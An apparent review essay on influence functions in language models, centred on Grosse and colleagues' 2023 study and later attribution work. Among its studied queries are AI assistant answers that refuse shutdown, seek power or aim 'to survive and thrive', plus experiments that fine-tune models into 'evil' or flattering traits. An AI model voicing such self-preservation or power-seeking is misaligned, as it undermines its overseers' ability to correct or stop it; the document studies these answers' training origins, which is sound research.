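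For simple facts like the one in the water query, the influential sequences often contained the fact itself at every model size. If this was true of the smallest model's ten sequences about water, it had English text with the right information and still gained nothing from it in Korean or Turkish. One reason might be that it had learned too little of either language to connect the English fact to queries in them. The researchers did not report how well each model handled the two languages, so the difference between small and large models could reflect knowledge of Korean and Turkish as much as a general capacity for abstraction.

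### Influence in the middle layers

A language model passes each token through its layers, from the lower layers, which receive the text, to the upper layers, which produce the prediction. In the largest model, influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, but it varied by query. It came mostly from the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and mostly from the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. Much of the influence on answers in which the assistant speaks as an AI also came from the middle layers, with some from the lower and upper layers.

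To find out what the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contribute, Grosse and colleagues re-ranked the 10,000 sequences that had scored highest in the original search, using only one third of the layers at a time. One query was the sentence about measuring inflation, with "the Consumer Price Index" as the answer. The top sequence for the upper layers was an article about retail prices in India, and for the lower layers it was a report on American price figures for July 2018. Both contain the index's name. The top sequence for the middle layers was a list of economic indicators that includes the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence but doesn't name the index.

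Influence also varied by layer for an answer in which the assistant says it aims "to survive and thrive". A management text about firms that "survive and thrive" had more influence through the upper layers, while an article about why a machine might disable its own off switch had more influence through the middle layers. According to Anthropic's summary, the bottom and top layers capture detailed wording, and the middle layers generalize by theme.

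These rankings compare parts of one model, so on their own they don't show how size matters. When the researchers plotted influence by layer for the smallest model, they found a roughly similar but less consistent arrangement. Quotations and simple facts again drew on the upper layers, and translations on the middle ones. The clear difference was in mathematics and programming, where the smallest model had no recognizable pattern. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this reflects its weaker grasp of those subjects, which would fit the examples of the lawsuit about clips and the repeated letters.

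Grosse and colleagues relate their result on the middle layers to earlier research that located factual knowledge there. But their own factual queries drew mainly on the upper layers, so the middle layers are not simply where a model keeps its knowledge. The upper layers may matter more for these queries because completing a familiar sentence depends heavily on choosing the exact next words, whatever else the model knows about the subject.

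### Reversing the order of a fact

The researchers noticed a limit to this abstraction while reading the influential sequences. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the top sequences consistently gave the information in the same order, with a phrase like "first President of the United States" before Washington's name. This held in the larger models even though the exact phrasing varied a good deal.

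The order might simply have been more common in the training data. To check, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training sequences and calculated the influence these would have, which the formula allows even for text the model has never seen. They used two invented facts so that the model could not rely on an association it already had: the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and the substance gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

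The scores changed with the wording of the training sequence as follows:

| Training sequence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| The fact in different words, with the answer last | Stays high |
| The same text without the answer | Falls to almost nothing |
| A version with a changed meaning | Falls |
| An unrelated text | Almost none |
| The fact with the answer first | Falls considerably |
| The answer first, with the rest of the fact removed | The same as for the whole reversed fact |

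The last two rows matter most. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" kept some influence, but cutting the sentence down to the name made no difference. The remaining influence therefore came entirely from the rare string "Zorald Pfaff", not from what the sentence says about him. The test with gleem gave the same result, and tests with real facts gave similar results.

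Translation had the same weakness. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential sequences had English text followed by a Mandarin translation. The researchers reported that swapping the two languages within these sequences cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they printed, the score fell less, to about a quarter of its original value, which was not far above the score of the Mandarin text alone.

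Grosse and colleagues offer an explanation based on the layers. When a model reads "The first President of the United States was", it processes those words starting in the lower layers and produces "George Washington" in the upper layers. In the reversed sentence, it processes Washington's name in the lower layers and predicts the office in the upper ones. The two sentences therefore train different parameters, and because the layers do not share parameters, an improvement in one layer does not carry over to another.

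This is a hypothesis. The researchers point out that influence scores are local, so full training might still teach a model to use facts in both directions. Later evidence made that possibility less likely. Grosse reported in his talk that another group fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it in the other, and the right answers were no more probable than chance. The group named this failure the reversal curse.

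The reversal tests narrow what "abstract" can mean. In the larger models, influence persisted when the text was reworded and, in the translation test, when its language changed, but not when the two halves of the fact were reversed. A passage can thus share its theme with an answer and strongly influence it without the model having learned the relation in a form it can use in either direction.

### Facts and famous quotations

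For simple factual queries, the difference between small and large models was much less clear. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size. For a query about inflation, the passage printed for the smallest model is from an economics text and states that the most common measure of inflation is the Consumer Price Index. The passage printed for the largest model is a jumble of quiz answers about national income that includes nearly the same statement.

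This is partly because texts relevant to such queries tend to share words with them. A text that explains how economists measure inflation, for example, will usually contain "inflation" and "Consumer Price Index", so a model that only matched words would still find informative passages. The difference between model sizes can only show up on queries where word overlap is not a reliable sign of relevance.

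The researchers also tested six famous quotations, including Tolstoy's line about unhappy families and part of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, to check that their method could detect copying. For every model they investigated, from the smallest to the largest, all of the top 100 sequences contained a nearly identical passage. The top sequence for the Tolstoy line was a review of a different novel that opens with it.

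A large model therefore does not always draw on abstract text. When the training data contains the exact words of a response, the passages containing them have the most influence at any model size. The researchers found no clear case in which one of the assistant's ordinary answers copied a whole sentence or followed the argument of a whole paragraph. The method would probably have detected such copying, since it readily found the quotations.

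### What crowdworkers made of the passages

The researchers themselves made nearly all the judgements so far about which passages are relevant. They also hired crowdworkers through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to read six top sequences for each of seven queries, summarize each sequence, and describe in about a sentence how it related to the query. The published results cover the models with 810 million, 6.4 billion and 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found most of the sequences relevant.

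The workers were encouraged to look for connections. They were told that the passages may have influenced a chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, though they were also asked to specify when a passage seemed completely irrelevant. Many found something to mention. One connected a passage about photography with the query about firing a bullet because photographers take "shots". A shared phrase also counted as a relationship, so these judgements do not distinguish token overlap from thematic relation.

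A stricter measure is the number of sequences that a worker flatly called unrelated or irrelevant, without suggesting even a far-fetched link. For six of the queries, the counts out of six are:

| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of a bullet without gravity or air resistance | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Who brought the Ring to Mount Doom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How inflation is measured | 0 | 0 | 0 |
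| First US president | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A babysitter's pay for 50 minutes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 36 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The number of irrelevant sequences falls as the models grow, but all seven of the smallest model's belong to the mathematics and programming queries. For the babysitting problem, the smallest model's list consisted of a text about a German politician and five pieces of program code. The one worker who found a link pointed only to the dollar signs in the code. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list already consisted mostly of texts with calculations, such as the percentages of ingredients in a recipe. On this query, the main change came with the first increase in model size, and the next increase added little.

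On the other four queries, workers dismissed none of the smallest model's sequences. Its list for the bullet question was almost entirely about physics, and one sequence contained the prompt's question word for word. For the first US president, it arguably had the best list of the three. Workers mentioned George Washington in their descriptions of four of its six sequences, two of the largest model's and none of the 6.4-billion-parameter model's. The largest model's top sequence for this query was a discussion of the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only link the worker found was that both texts mention a "first" of something.

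The inflation example supports the opposite conclusion when one looks beyond the printed passages. All six of the smallest model's sequences in the workers' list scored higher than the economics text that the researchers printed. The researchers had probably reached that text by skipping sequences with influence in only a few tokens. Most of the six were about inflation in some country or market, and only one, a set of headlines from Pakistan, mentioned measuring it by consumer prices. All six of the largest model's sequences mentioned the Consumer Price Index. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list did not mention it and included NASA reports that used "inflation" to describe lava flows. So even a simple fact can show a difference between the smallest and largest models, though not a steady improvement in between.

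These are quick judgements, and at least one seems wrong. A worker thought one of the largest model's programs solved the same problem as the binary search, but it appears to be the program the researchers identify as a sorting algorithm. Each query has only six sequences, so one or two such mistakes could change the result for that query. The contrast on the babysitting problem is large enough to remain despite such mistakes, but the differences on the bullet and first-president queries may not be.

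For the seventh query, the proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, the lists are more mixed than the printed passages suggest. Three of the largest model's six sequences concerned the design or dangers of AI. The others were a proposal for trading emissions permits, an account by someone paid to provoke people online, and a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell. One of the smallest model's sequences also concerned AI, describing a fear that authoritarian governments would misuse facial recognition, but it may have ranked highly only because it contained the phrase "race to the bottom". The 6.4-billion-parameter model's top sequence was about commercial uses of AI, and the workers found no connection between the answer and two of its other sequences, on herpes viruses and a baby monitor.

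## Whether high influence scores pick out the text that matters

An influence score is good evidence of where an answer came from only if three conditions hold. EK-FAC must estimate the PBRF accurately, the PBRF must resemble the result of retraining the model on different text, and the top-ranked texts must contain what the model learned the behaviour from, rather than merely share some other feature with the answer. Grosse and colleagues directly tested only the first condition. Evidence on the other two comes from other researchers, who mostly worked with much smaller models.

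### How accurately EK-FAC estimates the PBRF

Researchers have to train the model further to find the PBRF directly, putting extra weight on one text while keeping the model's predictions close to its old ones. With a large model, they can't be confident that this training has reached the right solution. Grosse and colleagues therefore ran most of their checks on small networks, where they could solve the problem accurately.

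The researchers used two numerical datasets, Concrete and Energy, and three datasets of small images. For each of ten random test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and measured how well the estimates correlated with the PBRF. They compared EK-FAC with the older LiSSA algorithm and with plain dot products between gradients. On every dataset, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with the PBRF more strongly than the dot products did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several test examples.

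Grosse and colleagues ran this check on only one language model, the smallest, which has 810 million parameters. They again used 500 training points, and averaged the correlations over five queries, including the refusal to be shut down and the sentence about measuring inflation. They could only approximate the PBRF for this model, using a large number of training steps. As before, EK-FAC and LiSSA performed similarly, and both did better than dot products.

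As with the inflation sentence, including the curvature changed the search results for the shutdown answer in the smallest model. The top sequence under EK-FAC was a talk about the 300 Spartans, which shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the answer, while dot products ranked a craft tutorial with no apparent connection first. The more accurate method therefore found the clearer word match, which suggests that the word matches reflect something the small model is sensitive to, not just poor estimates.

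The study's conclusions depend on the very highest scores, which the check probably missed. A random sample of 500 sequences has only about a 5 percent chance of including even one from the top 0.01 percent. The correlations therefore show that EK-FAC works for ordinary sequences, but its accuracy for the highest-scoring ones and for the three larger models is an extrapolation. Random errors would tend to push unrelated text to the top of a list, so they can't easily explain why the largest model's lists share the answer's theme. A systematic error that grew with model size might explain it, and a check at one size can't rule that out.

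### The difference from retraining

Retraining a model without science fiction would test whether it would still plead for its life. The PBRF instead describes how the finished model would change if its developers trained it slightly more on one science fiction story. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

Earlier results gave reason to doubt the scores. Grosse and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues (2021), among others, for the finding that influence functions poorly estimate the effect of retraining a neural network. Bae and colleagues explain most of the mismatch by arguing that the formula estimates something else, but this does not make the scores better at predicting the results of retraining.

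Retraining is also a noisy standard of comparison. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) studies the randomness between training runs, and later researchers cite it for the finding that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to this randomness. If the log-probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing one story lowers that log-probability by 0.1 on average, researchers would need about 800 independent runs with the story and 800 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. A single pair of runs would provide almost no evidence about the story's effect, so an influence score can disagree with one retraining experiment without being wrong.

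A change in log-probability also need not change a model's behaviour. *Concept Influence* cites Li and colleagues' *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) as finding that mathematically large influence scores can correspond to negligible changes in the meaning of a model's output. One possible reason is that a score concerns a single wording. A passage might make one refusal to be shut down more likely and a differently worded refusal less likely, leaving the overall chance of a refusal unchanged.

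### Removing the most influential sentences

The noise matters less when researchers remove thousands of texts at once, because the combined effect is easier to detect. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to study how language models learn grammar. Earlier experiments had found that models could learn a grammatical rule even after researchers removed the sentences that directly illustrated it. Other sentences must therefore provide indirect evidence, and Dai and colleagues used influence scores to look for them.

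The researchers trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting parameters. They tested each model on pairs of sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

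Influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly, which a pass or fail does not. Dai and colleagues therefore took the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and measured influence on the loss

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m). A pair with m = 0, where the model has no preference, has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with m = 4 has a weight of about 0.02. The scores therefore concentrate on pairs where the model's preference is weak. The researchers used EK-FAC for the curvature and divided each score by a measure of the training gradient's size, so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

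For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers filtered out the direct examples with handwritten rules and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then retrained each model without those sentences, using the same starting parameters and data order to keep random differences between runs small. For comparison, they retrained in separate runs without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies, and without the 60,000 best matches from BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The test pairs were not used in the scoring.

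Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the keyword matches lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3 points.

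For five phenomena, the corpus had enough direct examples for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 of those as well. To their surprise, this generally hurt less than removing the influential indirect evidence. They had removed only a sample of the direct examples, so enough may have remained to learn from.

The influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the phenomenon, and their rank was not mainly due to shared words. Their keyword-match scores were only 1.15 to 1.33 times those of the random group, and about half those of the BM25 group. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, they met the structural conditions in the researchers' filters at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. One influential sentence for the pair about Victoria was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Its reflexive pronoun refers to the subject of the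 verb, but the subject lacks the relative clause ("who left Victoria") that makes the test sentence difficult.

These models have less than a tenth as many parameters as Anthropic's smallest model, yet their influential sentences had more in common with the test sentences than shared words. The design of the test probably helped. The two sentences in each pair share almost all their words, so much of the influence of those words cancels out in the margin. Grosse and colleagues scored each answer on its own, so nothing cancelled the effect of shared words.

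Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of retraining's effect. The extra loss tended to be greatest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, for instance, the full models were right only 31 percent of the time. In such cases, removing the sentences may have changed the models' biases about the benchmark's stock phrasing more than their ability to apply a rule. The handwritten filters may also have let some direct examples through, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

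The result supports the claim that 60,000 high-scoring sentences matter together. It implies less about the 2023 study, in which Grosse and colleagues drew their conclusions from lists of at most a few hundred passages and often printed only one. They did not retrain any model without the passages they found. Doing so would take a lot of computation, since retraining took most of the 5,700 hours of processor time that Dai and colleagues used, even though their models were very small.

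### Looking for text that ought to matter

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose text that a model should need and checked whether influence scores picked it out. They split a corpus into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Success on those items apparently depended on the withheld sentences, so a good attribution method should rank some of those sentences near the top.

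The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models were versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For the main results on grammar, the researchers used the model trained on the most text. They trained another model on Wikipedia because their main corpus, an openly licensed collection called Common Corpus, contained little support for many of the facts.

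They compared three methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the separate estimate of each eigenvalue. That estimate had not clearly improved the results in their trials. Unlike the method of Grosse and colleagues, all three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length. Each search covered about 5 million sentences and ranked them by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect alternative.

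The table gives the best result of any method, measured as the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property. For comparison, the last column gives the result of keyword search with BM25 on the same task.

| Property | Example | Best share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Question structure | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About the same |
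| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest on both. This agrees with the 2023 finding that curvature matters, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that in earlier work on fine-tuned models, plain similarity and EK-FAC often performed equally well.

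The comparison with keyword search is less informative than it looks. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one search from the other leaves a search for "himself", which finds exactly the right sentences. With facts, the subtraction hurts keyword search. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so every sentence that mentions France scores well, whether or not it mentions Paris. Keyword search for facts improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. They also cite the earlier finding that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact.

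Most of the other sentences in the top ten were still somewhat related to the test item. For the item about the boy who hurt himself, one might say that a boy hurt his knee. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to the scaling of the gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

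Even when a top-ranked sentence had the right grammatical property, it usually contained the same instance of it as the test sentence, such as the same negation-dependent phrase, "at all". A different instance appeared in about 30 percent of these sentences for words that need a negation, 11 percent for quantifiers after "there", and under 3 percent on average for the other two phenomena. Finding text with the right property is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction than it may appear.

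A low recovery rate does not necessarily mean that a method has failed, because the sentences a linguist would choose may not be the ones a model relies on most. Dai and colleagues found that direct examples made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, and their retraining showed that the rest mattered. Facts are even harder to judge. Withholding the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points, which suggests the models could often guess the answer in other ways. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the sentences the methods selected, so they can't tell which of the unexpected ones were mistakes and which were indirect evidence.

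Sindlinger and colleagues tested scale by comparing models trained on different amounts of text. For reflexive pronouns, the share of top-ranked sentences with the property was significantly higher for models trained on less text, while models trained on more text drew more on related constructions. For the other three phenomena, the amount of text made only a modest difference. They consider this consistent with the view that larger models draw on more abstract structure, since reflexives have many related constructions and "there are few" is close to a fixed pattern. But only one phenomenon changed much, and each model was trained once. The researchers also switched from the small to the medium version of GPT-2 for the largest amounts of text, so model size and training text did not vary independently.

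For quantifiers, questions and facts, Sindlinger and colleagues got fairly similar rankings when they scored only the correct sentence, without subtracting the incorrect alternative. For reflexives and words that need a negation, the alternative was essential. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scored only the answer itself, which raises the question of whether their high-scoring passages made that answer more likely than an alternative would have been. To check this for the shutdown query, researchers would write a second answer that agreed to be shut down in similar words, and look for passages that raised the likelihood of the refusal more than that of the agreement. A story about a lonely computer might raise both, because it makes emotional talk about shutdown more likely in general.

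### Measuring influence on a concept

*Concept Influence* addresses the same weakness, arguing that scoring influence on a single answer favours text with similar wording, while researchers usually want to study a broader behaviour such as flattery or malice. It instead measures influence on the model's internal representation of that behaviour.

As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing texts that show the trait with texts that don't. The trait's strength for a text is the dot product of v and the activations. The new score keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the answer's log-probability with the gradient of this dot product. It estimates how much a training text would strengthen the trait, regardless of the words the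 model used to express it.

In one example, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a dataset that included extreme opinions. When asked about getting revenge, it recommended a weapon and padded its advice with remarks on identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the influential training texts by topic. Ordinary influence scores picked out legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while scores for an "evil" direction picked out historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The ordinary scores had a reasonable basis, since the model had to learn the legal phrases in its answer somewhere, but they did not identify what made the answer malicious.

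To test the scores, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained model for evil or flattery. Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. The concept scores gave the best results on all the datasets, but ordinary influence functions also worked.

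The advantage was smaller on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Concept scores did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest selections of data, though within the margin of error. They did better once the selection exceeded 10 percent. The best result came from a much simpler method that used no gradients and measured only how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction.

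These experiments are some of the better evidence that high scores identify text that changes behaviour, because the researchers used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and judged what the models did. But the experiments involved short additional training on small datasets, half of which the researchers had filled with harmful examples. Pretraining data is vastly larger, and the text that encourages a trait may be spread thinly across it. Concept scores also require researchers to choose a trait in advance. For the shutdown answer, directions for "fear of death" and "being an AI" might well produce different lists of high-scoring text, which would help separate explanations that a single score for the answer combines.

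### Two readings of the 2023 study

Later researchers disagree about what Grosse and colleagues found. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the study in their introduction as evidence that surface-level structure largely drives influence scores, but in their discussion of limitations they cite it for the finding that influence functions bring up more abstract structures at larger scale. Dai and colleagues cite only the second finding, and warn that their own results might differ in larger models.

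The study supports the view that high influence scores can reflect surface overlap in wording. For the shutdown answer, all of the smallest model's top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the answer, and most had little or no connection to it in meaning. The results on famous quotations, word order and the largest model's outer layers also support this view.

The evidence for abstract generalization comes mainly from the largest model, especially from its results on the parody query, the translation test and the middle layers. A method that could detect only shared words would be unlikely to produce such results.

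The surface reading is too strong as a general description of influence functions. It fits the smallest model and certain kinds of query, and it may well fit the GPT-2 models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained, which are smaller than any of Anthropic's four. The abstract reading also needs qualifying, because a theme shared by the top passages may not be what influenced the model. The largest model's top passage, about a computer named Hal, shares a subject, a tone and a conversational form with the refusal to be shut down. Grosse and colleagues suggest editing influential passages and recomputing their scores to find out which features matter, as they did with the invented facts, but they did not report such a test for the Hal passage.

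## Whether model size explains the difference

Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but their results also depended on which queries they chose, how they judged the passages, how much text they searched and how they estimated influence. A choice that affects every model alike can exaggerate or hide a difference between small and large models, but only a choice that affects them differently could create one. The difference might also come from something else that changes with size, such as how well a model already predicts the answer.

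### Choosing and judging the passages

The researchers picked their queries by hand to cover a wide range. Model size made little difference for famous quotations and a large difference for jokes and role-play, so the apparent overall effect of size depends on the mix of queries. This doesn't affect the comparison between models on any particular query, because every model received the same prompt and answer. But a hand-picked set can't be used to estimate how often thematic text ranks first for a large model's ordinary answers.

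The researchers judged whether a passage was related to an answer by reading it. They did not measure token overlap at each model size, although keyword-match scores like those of Dai and colleagues are easy to compute. Relying on reading alone is risky because a determined reader can find a theme in almost anything. For example, the man dying in the desert and the assistant that refuses to be shut down both want to survive, but so do the characters in many other stories.

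The crowdworkers saw only a query and a passage and weren't told where the passage came from, so they couldn't favour the larger model. They still called fewer of its passages irrelevant, but only on mathematics and programming queries, so their ratings do little to confirm the contrast for answers about AI.

Most of the printed examples come from the smallest and largest models, so they can't show whether the change is steady. The crowdworkers' lists for the 6.4-billion-parameter model suggest that it isn't. For the question about a bullet fired without gravity or air resistance, that model's top six sequences included an article about Bitcoin and two texts about rowing machines. One worker connected a rowing machine to the query through the word "resistance". The smallest model's list was almost entirely about physics.

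The query about the Ring and Mount Doom shows something similar. The middle model's list included a text about sports injuries that mentions a "Mount Doom Merryman" and another about a baseball league with a Middle-earth theme, while all six of the smallest model's sequences were about Tolkien's story or products based on it. On these two queries, the middle model seems to have matched words more crudely than the smallest model, which is an eighth of its size. Grosse and colleagues studied one model of each size, so they could not separate the effect of size from the quirks of a single training run.

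The researchers searched only a sample of the training data, which could also favour thematic passages. Passages that nearly repeat an unusual answer are rare, so a sample may contain none of them even if the full data does. For the quotation queries, such passages ranked first at every model size when the search found them. When the researchers used keyword search for the shutdown query, the candidates shared rare words with it, but the largest model's top passage was still the monologue about chronic illness, which resembles the refusal mainly in theme. This is only one query, but it suggests that thematic passages would still appear at the top of the list if the researchers had searched for closer word matches.

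### Passages with concentrated influence

Grosse and colleagues usually left sequences with highly concentrated influence out of the printed examples. If aₜ is the influence that comes from token t, their measure of concentration is

√(Σ aₜ²) / Σ |aₜ|.

When k tokens share the influence equally and the others have none, this ratio equals 1/√k. It is about 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three, so the limit of two thirds mainly removes sequences whose influence comes from one or two tokens. The rule could exclude a passage that matches the answer on a single rare name, but it would usually keep one that matches on a longer phrase, such as "a race to the bottom".

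Leaving out sequences that matched on a single word could distort the comparison if the rule removed more sequences at one size than at another. If it removed many from the largest model's list, that model would look more abstract than it is. For the inflation query, the rule probably favored the smallest model instead, by moving up an economics text that scored lower than six other sequences.

The researchers also manually skipped five of the smallest model's passages for the clips problem because those passages only repeated tokens. But the passage they printed for the same model's paperclip query is just the word "paper" repeated, so the printed examples don't follow a consistent standard.

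The lists that the crowdworkers read include the sequences that the rule would exclude, and the contrast on the babysitting problem appears in those lists too. So the rule may affect how strong the contrast looks in the printed examples, but it did not produce the contrast on that problem.

### A cruder estimate for the largest model

Grosse and colleagues split the curvature matrices into two blocks only for the 52-billion-parameter model, so any comparison of the smallest and largest models also compares two versions of the estimate. The trial that found little harm from splitting used five queries on the smallest model. It can't show that the effect is equally small in a model 64 times as large, or among the few highest-ranked sequences.

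Still, the split is an unlikely explanation. In the translation test, the influence of English text on Korean and Turkish answers already grew with model size across the three smaller models, none of which needed the split. A worse estimate of curvature should also make the top passages less relevant, not more thematic. They did become less relevant when the researchers ignored curvature altogether in the smallest model. Such an error is unlikely to explain why satire and fake news filled the largest model's top 50 passages for the parody query.

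### Surprising words in the answer

The difference may also arise because a larger assistant wrote many of the answers, and the smallest model may have assigned very low probabilities to some of the words in them. Those words could then dominate the answer's gradient and put passages that contain them at the top of the list. This explanation is conjecture, since Grosse and colleagues did not test it.

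This is plausible because of how a model computes probabilities. It first gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. If the answer's next token has probability p, raising its logit by a small amount δ raises its log-probability by about (1 − p)δ. The gain is almost δ for a token with a probability of 0.001, but only about 0.1δ for a token with a probability of 0.9. A training passage that raises both logits by the same small amount therefore raises the log-probability of the less likely token about ten times as much.

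The parody answer contains "Nickelback" and "ball-in-a-cup", which few models would predict in an answer about a prime minister. If the smallest model gave these words much lower probability than the largest did, a fan's post about the band would improve its predictions more than the largest model's. Dividing by the curvature could magnify the effect, because the name is rare. The largest model might already predict such names fairly well once the joke is under way. Its remaining uncertainty would be about whether the answer is a joke at all, which satire would help reduce.

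Surprise explains the results for some queries better than others. "The Consumer Price Index" is a predictable ending to a sentence about measuring inflation, and even the smallest model's top sequences for that query were mostly about inflation. But "clips" appears in the arithmetic prompt, and the letters A, B and C appear in the binary search prompt. A small model can often predict a word by copying it from the prompt, so surprise is a weaker explanation for its matches on "clips" and the letters.

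Researchers could test the idea by having each model write its own answers, or by choosing answers to which all the models assign equal probability. If the difference disappeared, it would still be a real effect of how well the models predict text, but it would need a different interpretation. A large model might have learned the name "Nickelback" from the same kind of post as the small one, but no longer gain much from another copy. Its list of influential text would then include text that could still improve its predictions, but omit some of the text it had already learned from.

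### Lower scores in the largest model

The scores printed beside the examples show another difference between the models.

| Query | 810 million | 52 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5.4 |
| Parody about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |
| Arithmetic problem about clips | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5.1 |
| Plan for making paperclips | 0.910 | 0.075 | 12 |
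| Assistant that wants power | 0.229 | 0.088 | 2.6 |
| How inflation is measured | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2.2 |
| Binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 9.9 |

In every row, the passage for the largest model has the lower score. By these estimates, one more copy of the post about Nickelback would make the smallest model about 13 times as likely to give the parody answer, while one more copy of the Brexit satire would make the largest model only about 10 percent more likely to give it.

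Some of the printed passages did not have the highest score. The largest model's passage ranked second for the clips problem, third for the binary search and fourth for the paperclip plan. For the clips problem, the printed passage scored 0.081 and the top passage scored 0.083. The smallest model's top passage for that problem, one of the five that the researchers skipped, scored 1.089. Comparing the two top passages would increase the ratio from about 5 to about 13.

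Scores did not fall steadily with size either. In the crowdworkers' lists, the highest score for the bullet query was 0.366 in the smallest model, 0.454 in the 6.4-billion-parameter model and 0.061 in the largest. For the Mount Doom query, the corresponding scores were 0.409, 0.715 and 0.119.

The 2023 finding therefore compares how texts rank within each model, not how strongly they influence it, which leaves open whether larger models respond more to thematic text. Suppose a story about a lonely ship's computer had a score of 0.1 for the shutdown answer in both the smallest and the largest model. In the smallest, a hundred passages that share the phrase "continue existing" with the answer might score 0.3 and push the story far down the list. If those passages scored only 0.02 in the largest, the story would rank first because the shared words had less influence, even though the story's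 own influence was the same.

The translation test suggests that larger models gain something from shared meaning. But each model had its own ten passages, so the test does not show how the same passage affects models of different sizes. Scoring the same passages in every model would show whether model size explains the difference.

### The same questions at 7 and 35 billion parameters

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, more directly compared two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million training passages by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems. As in the 2023 study, they used EK-FAC and ignored the attention layers.

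Both models received 20 problems about finding the slope of a line between two points, and 16 of the same factual questions. Each model wrote its own answers, which reduces the problem of scoring an answer that a small model would be unlikely to produce. Versions trained to follow instructions wrote the answers, while the gradients of the training passages came from the original pretrained models.

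For each shared question, Ruis and colleagues measured how well one model's 5 million scores correlated with the other's. The average correlation was only 0.02, and the highest was 0.19, for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in the same words. Within the 7-billion-parameter model, slope problems with different numbers had an average correlation of 0.32. The influential text was therefore more alike for different slope problems in that model than for the same question in the two models.

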